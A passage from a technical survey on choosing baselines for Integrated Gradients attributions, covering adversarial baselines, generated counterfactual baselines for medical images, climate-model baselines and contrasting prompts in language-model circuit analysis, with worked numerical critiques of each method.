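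The same example has a tie. The point (0.7, 0.4) on the boundary with B is as near as (0.4, 0.7), but it gives 0.3 and 0.6 instead. If the input moves from (1, 1) to (1, 1.01), A's boundary becomes the nearer one, and the first feature gets twice as much as the second. At (1.01, 1), the reverse is true. The definition has no rule for ties, and close to a tie, an invisible change in the picture can reverse the ranking of the features. Adversarial Gradient Integration would search towards both classes and add the results.

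Finding the nearest boundary point exactly is NP-hard for these networks, so it is impractical for large ones. Wang and colleagues approximate it by running several attacks and keeping the closest adversarial example. They use projected gradient descent with several distance limits, an automated version of it called AutoPGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes a misclassification. For a standard model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest adversarial example found by projected gradient descent alone was 0.412 away on average, and adding the Carlini–Wagner attack cut this to 0.120. On ImageNet, the extra attacks reduced the average distance only from 0.549 to 0.548.

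But on ImageNet the attacks succeeded for only 72.1 per cent of the pictures. When every attack on a picture fails, the procedure returns the last image that projected gradient descent reached, which the model still assigns to the original class. So for more than a quarter of the pictures, the baseline is neither on the decision boundary nor across it, and the argument about normals does not apply.

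The distances also show that the baseline differs very little from the picture. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the picture has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, a change of length 0.548, spread evenly, moves each value by about 0.0014. IG multiplies its average gradients by this small difference, so the heatmap depends on the details of the attack as well as on the gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned about this kind of artefact.

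Boundary-based IG uses a straight path, so it keeps completeness and symmetry, but it can lose linearity because its baseline depends on the model. Wang and colleagues object that Adversarial Gradient Integration follows a winding search path that need not end at a close adversarial example and breaks symmetry. Their example of broken symmetry uses the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). A path that raises first $x_1$ and then $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$. They write that the straight path would give each feature 1, but completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1. The function also has no gradient anywhere on that straight line, for the same reason as $\max(x_1, x_2)$ in the counterexample by Lerma and Lucas. The example shows only that some curved paths break symmetry.

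### Whichever class comes first

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFABA*, consider the straight path of Boundary-based IG too limited and its separate boundary search too slow. They also criticise Adversarial Gradient Integration for its heavy computation and because a targeted attack can miss the nearest boundary. If the input's nearest boundary is with class B, for example, a search towards class C will not find it.

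MFABA, short for More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution, uses an untargeted attack. It raises the loss $L = -\ln p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the true class, and accepts whichever class overtakes. The search stops when the prediction changes or after a set number of steps. It usually takes 3 to 10 steps. If $x_0$ is the input, $x_n$ the last image and $g_j$ the gradient of the loss at $x_j$, the attributions are

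$$A = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} (x_{j+1} - x_j) \odot \frac{g_j + g_{j+1}}{2} .$$

Zhu and colleagues derive this from a second-order Taylor expansion, which includes the curvature of the loss. Computing the curvature directly would take a lot of computation, so they estimate it from the difference between successive gradients. This gives the trapezoid rule, a standard way to approximate an integral. For example, if $L = x^2$ and one step goes from 1 to 2, the gradient at the start estimates the rise in $L$ as 2, whereas the average of the gradients at both ends gives the exact rise, 3. The sum therefore approximates the same integral more accurately. Wang and colleagues also used the trapezoid rule for Boundary-based IG.

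MFABA's attributions sum to the increase in the loss, not the fall in the probability. Zhu and colleagues note that the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the probability multiplied by $-1/p_t$. At any one point this factor affects only the gradient's length, as they say, but it grows along the path, so later steps get more weight. In a two-class model, the same change in the logits counts 250 times as much at the boundary as at a probability of 99.9 per cent if the method explains the probability, and 500 times as much if it explains the loss. MFABA therefore gives even more weight to the last images before the boundary.

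It also matters whether the loss is computed from softmax probabilities or raw scores. In an example from the paper, an attack changes the raw scores of classes A, B and C from (0.4, 0.5, 0.55) to (0.5, 0.65, 0.6). The prediction changes from C to B even though C's raw score rises by 0.05, so attributing the raw score would give the features a total of −0.05. The softmax probability of C falls from 0.356 to 0.338, in line with the changed prediction, so MFABA uses the softmax probability.

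The user can choose a "smooth" step, which uses the sign of the gradient and so moves every pixel equally far, or a "sharp" step, which divides the gradient by its length and so moves pixels with larger gradients further. This choice has a large effect on the heatmap. If two pixels have gradients of 0.71 and 0.01 that barely change during a step, the first gets 71 times as much credit as the second with the smooth step. With the sharp step it gets about 5,000 times as much, because the gradient determines both how far a pixel moves and how much credit it gets for a given distance.

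MFABA uses the gradient of the loss both to change the image and to assign credit, whereas Adversarial Gradient Integration uses the gradients of two different classes. A step along the loss gradient changes pixels in the direction that raises the loss, so their contributions are nearly always positive. A contribution can be negative only if the pixel's gradient reverses sign within a step and becomes larger in magnitude. The heatmap therefore shows which pixels the prediction is sensitive to, but rarely shows that a pixel counts against the prediction.

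Zhu and colleagues say that MFABA satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance. The first part of sensitivity applies only when the baseline and the input differ in a single feature, which almost never happens when an attack changes nearly every pixel. Completeness, which here means that the attributions sum to the change in the loss between the baseline and the input, is more useful.

### Attacks that would fool other models

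Another objection to targeted attacks, from *AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2024), is that the search may cross the boundaries of several other classes on the way to its target, accumulating attribution throughout. The paper also argues that because training examples generally lie far from class boundaries, a boundary's exact position may be an arbitrary result of training, and an attack that exploits it overfits to one model.

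Their remedy comes from transferable attacks, which aim to find adversarial examples on one model that also fool others. AttEXplore uses an attack of this kind based on the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. At each step, it makes $N$ altered copies of the current image $x_t$. It adds noise to the pixels, transforms the result, multiplies the strength of each wave by a random number near 1, and transforms back. It then averages the gradient of the loss over the copies:

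$$g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla L(\tilde x_{t,n}), \qquad \Delta x_t = \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t), \qquad A \leftarrow A + \Delta x_t \odot g_t .$$

Here $\tilde x_{t,n}$ is the $n$-th altered copy and $\eta$ is the step size. Since a number multiplied by its sign is its absolute value, each step adds $\eta|g_t|$, so no pixel can receive a negative attribution.

Zhu and colleagues describe the procedure as exploring the model's parameters. They argue that changing the input is to some extent equivalent to changing the weights. For example, a linear model with weights (1, 2) and input (3, 4) outputs 11, and setting either the first input or the first weight to zero gives 8. The argument works for a linear model, where each weight multiplies one input. But a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so changing one pixel is not the same as changing a weight.

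The averaging affects completeness too. Suppose the loss is $x^3$, the path runs from 0 to 1 in small steps, and the copies differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The loss rises by 1, but the averaged gradients add up to 1.75 because they are the gradients of a smoothed version of the function. The attributions therefore need not sum to the change in the loss of the model being explained.

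The larger difficulty is that an attack designed to transfer will tend to overlook any quirk that this model relies on and other models lack. Zhu and colleagues themselves say that attribution should rigorously explain a model with its current parameters. Such an attack is therefore more useful for studying the photograph than for checking the model.

*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, a 2024 extension by some of the same researchers, replaces the attack again. Its first version, AttEXplore+, offers ten transferable attacks, including some that carry momentum from one step to the next and some that randomly resize the picture. The second version, AttEXplore++, uses the most successful ones, such as Momentum Integrated Gradients, which computes integrated gradients during its search and so needs its own baseline. The extension also studies how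 the noise level and other random settings affect the heatmap, which the 2024 original largely did not examine.

### The ABE paper's objections

In *ABE*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a toolkit of 17 attribution methods and criticize the earlier adversarial ones. They say Adversarial Gradient Integration considers the decision boundary of only one model, explores a restricted range of inputs because its attacks are targeted, and is slow for complex inputs. They also fault MFABA for relying on a basic attack. Zhu is the first author of MFABA, AttEXplore and ABE, so the criticisms of Adversarial Gradient Integration come from researchers who have developed alternatives to it.

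Of the three complaints, the one about computation is the hardest to dispute. The complaint about using one model matters only if the explanation is supposed to hold for other models. A user needs a targeted attack to ask about a specific alternative, because an untargeted attack doesn't let the user choose it. The Local Attribution method in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) combines targeted and untargeted phases.

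ABE describes all these methods as one loop that repeatedly chooses a small change to the input, multiplies it by the gradient and adds the result to the attributions. Zhu and colleagues prove that this loop satisfies completeness whatever rule is used to choose the changes. The proof assumes that each step is small enough for the gradient to give the exact change in output, and that the gradient is computed at the current image. AttEXplore does not meet the second assumption, although the ABE paper counts it as complete.

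The same paper describes Adversarial Gradient Integration as complete only locally, whereas Wang and colleagues call it complete without qualification. Both descriptions can be right, because completeness holds for each false class separately, but the total over all classes does not correspond to any single baseline.

Zhu and colleagues also see an advantage in losing linearity. Other researchers have proved that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some tasks. Since adversarial methods aren't linear, Zhu and colleagues conclude that these impossibility theorems don't apply to them and that they will do better than random. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a theorem that doesn't apply to a method can't show how well the method performs.

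Their argument for sign steps is better. If no feature may move by more than $\epsilon$, the change that alters the output most, to a first approximation, moves every feature by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. But this depends on measuring the size of a change by its largest entry. For the linear score $2x_1 + x_2$, both features then move equally and split the credit 2 to 1. If the limit applies to the straight-line distance instead, the best step is proportional to the gradient, and the split is 4 to 1. If it applies to the sum of the absolute changes, only the first feature moves, and it gets all the credit. "The smallest change that alters the prediction" is therefore an incomplete definition unless it specifies how to measure size.

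### IG²

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, object to ordinary adversarial examples as baselines because they usually look nothing like real members of the other class. They also object to using real examples directly, as Expected Gradients does, since a randomly chosen picture has little to do with the one being explained. IG² uses a real example from another class, the reference, only as a target. It looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the network represent the picture as it represents the reference $x^r$:

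$$\min_\delta \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x^r)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the activations in the layer before the output. The search takes a fixed number $k$ of gradient steps, each of length $\eta$. The last image is the baseline, and the method integrates the gradient of the original class's score along the search path. Each contribution is a product of two gradients, one for the original prediction and one for the distance to the reference, hence the name.

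Adversarial Gradient Integration used a path and baseline that both depend on the model three years before IG², which Zhuo and Ge call the first path method to do so. Both methods also multiply two gradients. They differ in that IG² keeps the size of the second gradient instead of only its sign, and moves towards a particular example's features instead of a high class score.

Zhuo and Ge want a baseline to belong to the other class, be realistic and relate to the input, and they say theirs meets all three conditions. The algorithm doesn't enforce the first, because it runs for $k$ steps and never checks the prediction. It doesn't enforce realism either. They describe the search as an adversarial attack without the usual limit on distance, and matching the activations in one layer doesn't force the pixels to form a believable picture.

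They disagree with Wang and colleagues about symmetry on curved paths. If two features have equal values in the input and swapping them never changes the activations, their gradients in the search are also equal. The features therefore change by the same amount at every step and get equal attributions. The proof is sound, but it requires the activations to be symmetric as well as the output.

Zhuo and Ge make the same substitution for implementation invariance, where it matters more. They require equal attributions only from networks with equal activations in the chosen layer, but the original axiom covers all networks with equal outputs. Suppose one network has the activations $(x_1, x_2)$ and adds them, while another has $(10x_1, x_2)$ and multiplies the first by 0.1 before adding, so both compute $x_1 + x_2$. With the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the first step of the search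 gives the two features equal credit in the first network, but gives $x_1$ 100 times as much as $x_2$ in the second. Using the output layer for $\phi$ would avoid this, but the default is the layer before it.

Zhuo and Ge's illustration also raises a doubt about completeness. The function is $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$, the input is (3, 3) and the reference is (0, 0). On the straight line from the reference to the input, $x_1$ is always the larger term, so IG attributes 3 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. IG² first lowers $x_1$ until the two terms are equal, then lowers whichever is larger, zigzagging down to (0, 1), where the output is 0. This gives $x_2$ some credit, which they consider more reasonable.

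However, multiplying each step by the gradient at its start and adding up the products gives about 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, a total of 5, while the output falls by only 3. Each step of the zigzag crosses the kink, where the other term becomes the larger and the output stops falling, so the gradient at the start of the step overestimates the fall. Smaller steps do not help, because the path then crosses the kink more often. Deep ReLU networks have many kinks, so users should check the sum against the change in output before they rely on it.

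Zhuo and Ge report that IG² attributions also depend on the reference, and more on its class than on which example of that class the user picks. In a photograph of a saxophone and its player, IG² attributes less to the player when the reference comes from a closely related class. For a Doberman on a plain background, references from unrelated classes produce attributions that cover more of the dog but are noisier elsewhere. Zhuo and Ge advise choosing between related and unrelated classes according to what else is in the picture.

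This advice makes it easy for users to pick the references that give the heatmap they expected. Their default of averaging over one or two references from each of many classes is safer, but users then have to choose the classes, and the average can hide opposing attributions.

### Unlearning the picture

Choi and colleagues want a baseline that is close to the input, less informative to the model, and connected to the input by a path on which the model's confidence rises steadily. They obtain one by briefly changing the model instead of naming another class. Their method, UNI, borrows from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. Its algorithm runs as follows:

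1. Take the model $F$ with its trained weights $\theta$, the picture $x$ and its label $y$. The user sets an unlearning step $\eta$, a number of search steps $T$ and their size $\mu$, a distance $\varepsilon$, and a number of integration steps $B$. The defaults are 1, 10, 0.1, 0.25 and 15.
2. Choose an initial change $\delta$ to the picture.
3. Take one step in weight space that raises the loss on this picture: $\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L / \|\nabla_\theta L\|$.
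4. Measure how far the original model's output on the changed picture is from the unlearned model's output on the original picture: $C = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(x;\hat\theta)\,\|\,F(x+\delta;\theta)\big)$.
5. Reduce this difference with a step $\delta \leftarrow \delta - \mu\nabla_\delta C$, then rescale the change to length $\varepsilon$: $\delta \leftarrow \varepsilon\,\delta/\|\delta\|$. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until $T$ search steps are complete.
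6. Use $x' = x + \delta$ as the baseline and apply ordinary IG along the straight line, with the original weights and $B$ integration steps.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ in step 4 is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ. Suppose the original model gives three classes the probabilities (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), and the unlearned model gives (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). The divergence starts at about 0.32. An input with the output (0.60, 0.38, 0.02) would match the unlearned model's probability for the first class exactly, but the divergence would still be 0.20.

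Choi and colleagues use a toy model made of three Gaussian bumps to explain why they match the whole output. They unlearn the point (2, 5) from this model. Four points match the unlearned model's total output, and the limit on distance leaves two of them. At one of these, the two bumps that aren't around (2, 5) supply part of the output. Matching each bump separately selects the other point, where only the bump around (2, 5) matters. Choi and colleagues hope that matching the whole output also keeps the baseline on the same linear piece of the network as the input, as weak dependence requires.

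Step 5 sets the length of the change to exactly $\varepsilon$, even if a closer image would match better, so the search chooses only the direction. A change of length 0.25 is less than half the average distance to the adversarial examples that Wang and colleagues found on ImageNet, so many of these baselines probably stay in the original class. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different models and may have scaled the pixels differently. The model's lower confidence on these baselines represents missing features, even though a person would see almost no difference from the original image.

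To test the third requirement, Choi and colleagues measured path monotonicity, the rank correlation between position on the path and the model's confidence. A score of 1 means confidence rises at every step from the baseline to the input. On ResNet-18, UNI averaged 0.97 and IG averaged 0.69. On the five other networks, UNI scored between 0.89 and 0.99, and IG between 0.28 and 0.88.

Rising confidence is useful because it avoids stretches of the path whose credits cancel out. But UNI scores high partly because it searches for a lower-confidence image very close to the input, and a network's output tends to change steadily over such a short distance. A black image is much further away. The comparison also leaves out adversarial baselines, which are close to the input too, so it can't show that unlearning is what makes the path monotonic. The standard deviation on ResNet-18 is 0.222, which is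 large for an average of 0.97 when no score can exceed 1. A spread of roughly that size would result if confidence rose steadily for almost every picture but fell steadily for one or two in a hundred.

UNI keeps completeness because it ends with ordinary IG. It does not generally keep implementation invariance, because the unlearning step depends on the network's weights and not only on the function they compute. Suppose a model's score is $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are weights and the input is $x = 1$. With $a = b = 1$, the score is 1, and moving the weights a distance of 1 in the direction that lowers the score fastest brings it to 0.09. With $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, the score is still 1, but a step of the same length brings it to about −9. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore give the search different targets and end up with different baselines.

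UNI has five settings, one of which fixes the distance to the baseline in advance, so Choi and colleagues go too far when they claim that it eliminates all assumptions except the model's own.

### Across the boundary, on it or short of it

The methods differ most in what they search for and when they stop.

| Method | Objective of the search | Distance limit and stopping point | Path | Settings the user must choose |
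|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | Raise the score of a chosen false class | Limited by the number of steps; stops when that class scores highest | Search path | False classes, step size, maximum steps |
| Boundary-based IG | Find the nearest input in any other class | Largest distance allowed in the attacks | Straight | Attacks, their distance limits and steps |
| MFABA | Raise the loss | Limited by the number of steps; stops when the prediction changes | Search path | Sharp or smooth steps, step size, maximum steps |
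| AttEXplore | Raise the loss on altered copies | Step size times number of steps | Search path | Number of copies, two noise levels, step size, number of steps |
| AttEXplore++ | Raise the loss with another transferable attack | Fixed maximum distance | Search path | Attack, maximum distance, number of steps, random settings |
| IG² | Match the activations of a reference | Step size times number of steps; no check of the class | Search path | References, layer, step size, number of steps |
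| UNI | Match the output of the unlearned model | Always exactly $\varepsilon$ | Straight | Unlearning step, search steps and their size, $\varepsilon$, integration steps |

The stopping point can decide which feature comes out as the more important. Take the function used earlier for Local Path Integration, which is $3x_1 + x_2$ when both features are above 1 and $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both are at most 1. Let the input be (1.5, 1.5), where the output is 6, and suppose that the model changes its prediction when the output falls below 3. Sign steps lower both features equally, so the search moves down the diagonal:

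| Baseline | Position | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Share of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.2) | Lower score, same class | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% |
| (0.75, 0.75) | On the boundary | 1.75 | 1.25 | 58% |
| (0.25, 0.25) | Well across the boundary | 2.25 | 2.75 | 45% |

Choi and colleagues would defend the first baseline because it reflects how the model treats inputs very like this one. That comparison doesn't explain what would have changed the prediction, so Wang and colleagues choose the second. For a question about the class, their baseline seems the best-motivated place to stop. A shorter path leaves out part of what keeps the input in its class, and a longer one adds changes that weren't needed to move it out.

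The third baseline is harder to justify unless the user has named a class. Adversarial Gradient Integration may have to pass through other classes to reach its target, and the boundary with the target may be far away. MFABA stops as soon as the prediction changes, so it overshoots by at most one step. IG² doesn't stop when the prediction changes, so doubling the number of steps may move the baseline from the second row of the table to the third and reverse the ranking of the features.

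## Realistic counterfactuals as baselines

A gradient search can change the predicted class of an image without making the image look like a member of the new class. Some researchers think such an image should not be used as a baseline. In their view, the user chooses a baseline to ask "why this and not that?", and so should first decide what "that" is and then find a plausible example of it. A doctor who asks why a model diagnosed a tumour would like to compare the scan with one of the same patient without the tumour. Usually no such scan exists, so these researchers train a second network to generate one.

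### One class against another

In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) give the example of a classifier for apples, oranges and bananas. Roundness separates apples from bananas but not from oranges, so an answer to "why an apple and not an orange?" should be based on colour.

Shih and colleagues propose using an image of an orange as the baseline. The more obvious method is to keep a black baseline and apply IG to the apple score minus the orange score, but they argue that this gives nearly the same result as using the apple score alone. The orange score is near zero for both the apple and the black image, and probably stays near zero on the line between them.

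The ideal baseline, as they define it, is the closest realistic picture in the target class, whether or not it is in the training data. In practice they look for a picture $\tilde x$ that minimises three terms together:

$$\|x-\tilde x\| \;-\; \log R(\tilde x)\;-\;\log S_t(\tilde x).$$

Here $R$ is the probability that the picture is realistic, and $S_t$ is the probability that the classifier being explained assigns to the target class $t$. Without $R$, the formula describes a targeted adversarial attack. The nearest training picture of the target class would be realistic but is often quite different from the input.

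The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes pictures and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" refers to training these two networks against each other, not to an attack on the classifier. GANMEX adapts StarGAN, whose generator takes a picture and a class and redraws the picture as a member of that class. StarGAN trains its own network to recognise the classes. GANMEX instead uses the classifier being explained, with its weights fixed, so the generator learns to make pictures that this classifier assigns to the requested class, such as "orange". It also adds a penalty on the distance between the generated picture and the input.

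For the question "why 0 and not 6?", the generated baseline keeps the C-shaped part of the zero, erases its top right corner and completes the lower loop. IG can then assign attribution only to the strokes that differ.

Shih and colleagues report better results with their generated baseline than with a zero baseline, the nearest training picture, or Expected Gradients restricted to the target class. They also tested StarGAN without each of their two changes. Without the distance penalty, the generated picture could end up further from the input. The heatmaps failed the randomisation checks when the explained classifier was left out of StarGAN. This is expected, since such a generator produces the same baseline whatever the classifier has learned.

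The generator can still learn to attack the classifier, because the class term rewards it for raising the target probability by any means, including a faint pattern that the discriminator misses. The user's choice of weights also determines whether the apple is compared with a borderline orange or a clear one. Suppose we ignore realism and each unit of distance raises the log-odds of the target class by 1. If the class term has twice the weight of the distance term, the best baseline has a target probability of 0.5, which is on the decision boundary. With ten times the weight, the probability is 0.9.

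### Integrating through a generator

The images on a straight line between two realistic images may not be realistic themselves. The midpoint between a 0 and a 6, for example, is a faint overlay of the two. *medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022) therefore follows a path through the generator's latent space, the space of codes from which the generator makes images.

Their generator builds a medical image from two codes, $z_1$ for anatomy and $z_2$ for disease. Setting $z_2$ to zero gives a healthy image, and random values give diseased ones. The design reflects the assumption that a given anatomy has one healthy appearance but can show disease in many ways. As in GANMEX, the classifier being explained guides the generator's training while its own weights stay fixed.

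To explain a diseased image, the method first searches for the two codes whose picture best matches the image's pixels and the classifier's output for it. It then sets $z_2$ to zero, which produces a healthy version with the same anatomy. Finally, it restores $z_2$ gradually and averages the classifier's gradients over the pictures on the way. With $G$ for the generator and $C$ for the classifier's score, Latent IG is

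$$\big[G(z_1,z_2)-G(z_1,0)\big]\odot\int_0^1 \nabla_x C\big(G(z_1,\alpha z_2)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

Latent IG is not quite a path method, because it multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the two endpoints, even though the route between them usually curves in pixel space. Suppose two pixels follow the route $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ and the score is $x_1x_2$, which rises from 0 to 1. A path method attributes 1/3 to the first pixel and 2/3 to the second. Latent IG attributes 1/3 and 1/2, which sum to 5/6 instead of 1, so completeness is not guaranteed when the route curves.

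Dravid and colleagues tried the generator with a classifier for COVID-19 in chest X-rays and one for brain tumours, which were 75.0 and 85.2 per cent accurate on real images. On generated images, the classifiers' predictions matched the class requested from the generator 93.7 and 99.2 per cent of the time. Dravid and colleagues conclude that the generator has captured what the classifiers learned. That is likely, but the figures also mean that the generated images are much clearer cases to these classifiers than real images are.

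### Healthy versions of medical images

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) object that Latent IG never explains the actual image, because its path ends at the generator's reconstruction. They keep the straight-line path of ordinary IG and change only the baseline.

Their motivating example is manometry, which maps the pressure in the oesophagus during swallowing. In several disorders the symptom is weak or absent pressure. A baseline of zeros hides this symptom, just as a black baseline hides dark objects in photographs. A black baseline can also hide a collapsed lung, which may appear as a dark region on an X-ray.

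They propose a stricter definition of missingness, called semantic missingness. The baseline must be a plausible medical image, close to the input, for which the model's disease score is near zero. They define a perfect counterfactual baseline $\mathrm{CF}^*$ as one that has a neutral prediction and differs from the input only in a minimal set $S$ of features that cause the input's prediction. The difference in score between the two images must depend only on the features in $S$.

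By the first proposition, if the score is continuously differentiable and $\mathrm{CF}^*$ is the baseline, every feature outside $S$ receives an attribution of zero, and the attributions inside $S$ sum to the change in the score. The proof uses only completeness and the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero outside $S$. The same argument would work for a black square pasted anywhere on the image, since all the attribution would fall inside the square. So the proposition doesn't show that IG finds the causes of a prediction, because the definition already places them in $S$.

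The second proposition concerns imperfect counterfactuals. It assumes that the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that no partial derivative exceeds $G_\infty$ in size along the integration paths. For any baseline $b$,

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x;b)-\mathrm{IG}(x;\mathrm{CF}^*)\| \;\le\; \Big(\tfrac{L}{2}\|x-\mathrm{CF}^*\|+G_\infty\Big)\,\|b-\mathrm{CF}^*\| .$$

The $L$ term accounts for the different gradients along the new line, and the $G_\infty$ term accounts for the different distance each feature moves. A ReLU network violates the first assumption wherever the line crosses a kink.

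This result limits only the worst case. It doesn't guarantee that attributions improve as the baseline approaches $\mathrm{CF}^*$, although Geiger and colleagues later describe it that way. Suppose the score is $x_1$, whatever the value of $x_2$, the input is (1, 0), and the perfect counterfactual is (0, 0). The baseline (0.5, 0) is 0.5 away from the perfect counterfactual and gives the first feature an attribution of 0.5 instead of 1. The baseline (0, 10) is 10 away but gives exactly the right attributions, because it is wrong only in a feature the model doesn't use.

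They generate the healthy images in two ways. The first uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Gradient descent starts from the diseased image's code and changes it until the explained classifier is 99 per cent confident that the reconstruction is healthy, or until it has taken 50 steps. The second uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It adds noise to the diseased image and then removes it while steering towards the healthy class, without using the explained classifier. A final step restores regions that changed only slightly.

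Neither procedure fully matches the definitions. In a two-class model, 99 per cent confidence in "healthy" means log-odds of about −4.6 for the disease, which is far from neutral. The formula for the VAE search includes a term that keeps the result close to the input, but the experiments set its weight to zero and rely on starting the search near the input. The diffusion procedure includes no check that the classifier labels its result healthy.

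The evaluation used 80 manometry maps, 263 chest X-rays with a collapsed lung and 277 brain scans with a tumour. Experts had outlined the diseased region in each one. The table gives the share of total attribution that fell outside the outline, where lower is better.

| Baseline or comparison method | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
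| Expected Gradients | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Random healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| IG² | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Latent IG, adapted | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Diffusion counterfactual | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| VAE counterfactual | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The counterfactuals help most on manometry, where a zero baseline matches the symptom. Brain tumours mostly appear bright, so a zero baseline does fairly well on them. On chest X-rays, a blurred copy of the input does as well as the generated images. Random healthy images do worse than the counterfactuals on all three datasets, which supports the claim that the baseline should belong to the same patient. The Latent IG row is less informative because the adapted version follows a straight line between two reconstructed images, omitting the latent path that defines the method.

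One could also skip IG and show the difference between the image and its healthy version. When this was tried, 87 to 97 per cent of the total difference fell outside the outline, because the generators make small changes everywhere. IG gives less weight to changes that have little effect on the classifier's output.

To test baselines against known counterfactuals, Geiger and colleagues implanted tumour-shaped objects in healthy brain images and trained a new classifier to detect them. The untouched image is then the exact $\mathrm{CF}^*$. As they moved the baseline from this image, through the two generated versions, to zeros, the mean squared error between heatmap and outline rose gradually, as did the share of attribution outside the outline. The exact counterfactual was bound to score well because it equals the input everywhere outside the implanted object. But since the decline was gradual,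 a moderately inaccurate generator may still be better than zeros.

### Different questions about the climate

In medicine, "healthy" is an obvious alternative. Regression has no second class, so the user must specify the comparison. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a small network on 70 climate simulations and tested it on 10 more. Given one simulation's map of temperatures for a year, it estimates the global average temperature due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, without the natural variation of that simulation. For a simulated map of 2022, it gave 15.4 °C. They explained this one prediction with four baselines:

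| Baseline | Output at baseline | Sum of attributions | Where the attributions are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | 15.4 | Between 55° south and 55° north, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

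The first row explains why the Earth is not at freezing point, and the second why 2022 is warmer than the nineteenth century. The Himalayas matter a lot for the second question but little for the first. Neither heatmap is better, because they answer different questions. Deep SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, gave almost the same four maps, so in this case the baseline mattered far more than the method.

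A realistic baseline also makes it easier to see what the network ignores. The simulated 2025 has a strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern, a natural swing in Pacific temperatures. The two years differ sharply in that region, but it gets little attribution, a result that a zero baseline could not have isolated. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to treat the swing as natural variation.

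Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, check explanations against known equations. They use the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables $x$, $y$ and $z$:

$$\dot x = 10(y-x), \qquad \dot y = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \dot z = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z .$$

A network learned to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead with an $R^2$ of 0.9999. Higgs and colleagues then calculated reference explanations from the equations, without using the network. They made separate references for plain gradients, for methods with a built-in reference point, and for methods such as IG where the user supplies the baseline. The three kinds of method turned out to measure different things instead of approximating one true explanation.

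They also found that explanations of the network can differ most from the physical references where its forecasts are best. The references therefore can't replace an explanation of the network. If IG's attributions differ from the physics, they may still be correct, because the network may have reached a good forecast in another way.

### Contrasting prompts

Researchers use the same idea to find circuits in language models, which are the components and connections that carry out a particular task. They run the model on an original prompt and a contrasting one, then replace the signal on one connection in the first run with its value from the second. If the answer changes, the connection matters. Testing every connection this way is slow, so edge attribution patching estimates each effect by multiplying the change in the signal by a gradient.

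A single gradient can miss saturated effects, as it does in image classifiers. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) therefore average the gradient over points between the embeddings of the original prompt and a contrasting prompt, which serves as the baseline. Mueller and colleagues (2025) included this method in *MIB*, which compares methods for locating circuits. Attribution methods and learned masks did best on the benchmark.

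A model should complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the contrasting prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". Only that word differs between the prompts, so the embeddings of all the other words get a score of zero. The resulting circuit shows how the model uses the repeated name, but not why it predicts a name at all, because both prompts require one. Although both prompts are ordinary English, an embedding halfway between "John" and "Mary" doesn't correspond to any word, so the path has the same weakness as a straight line between two pictures.

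*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares replacing words with similar words against adding random noise to the embeddings, using ordinary patching without the integral. The two contrasts could locate the same behaviour in different components. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words, because noise can push the model outside its normal range of inputs.

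### What the generator adds

A generated baseline makes the explanation depend on a second model, the generator. If the generator has learned that healthy scans are slightly brighter, it will brighten the whole scan, and the heatmap may highlight regions unrelated to the disease. Shih and colleagues argue that an earlier method, which filled in parts of a picture with a pre-trained generator, produced heatmaps that reflected the generator more than the classifier.

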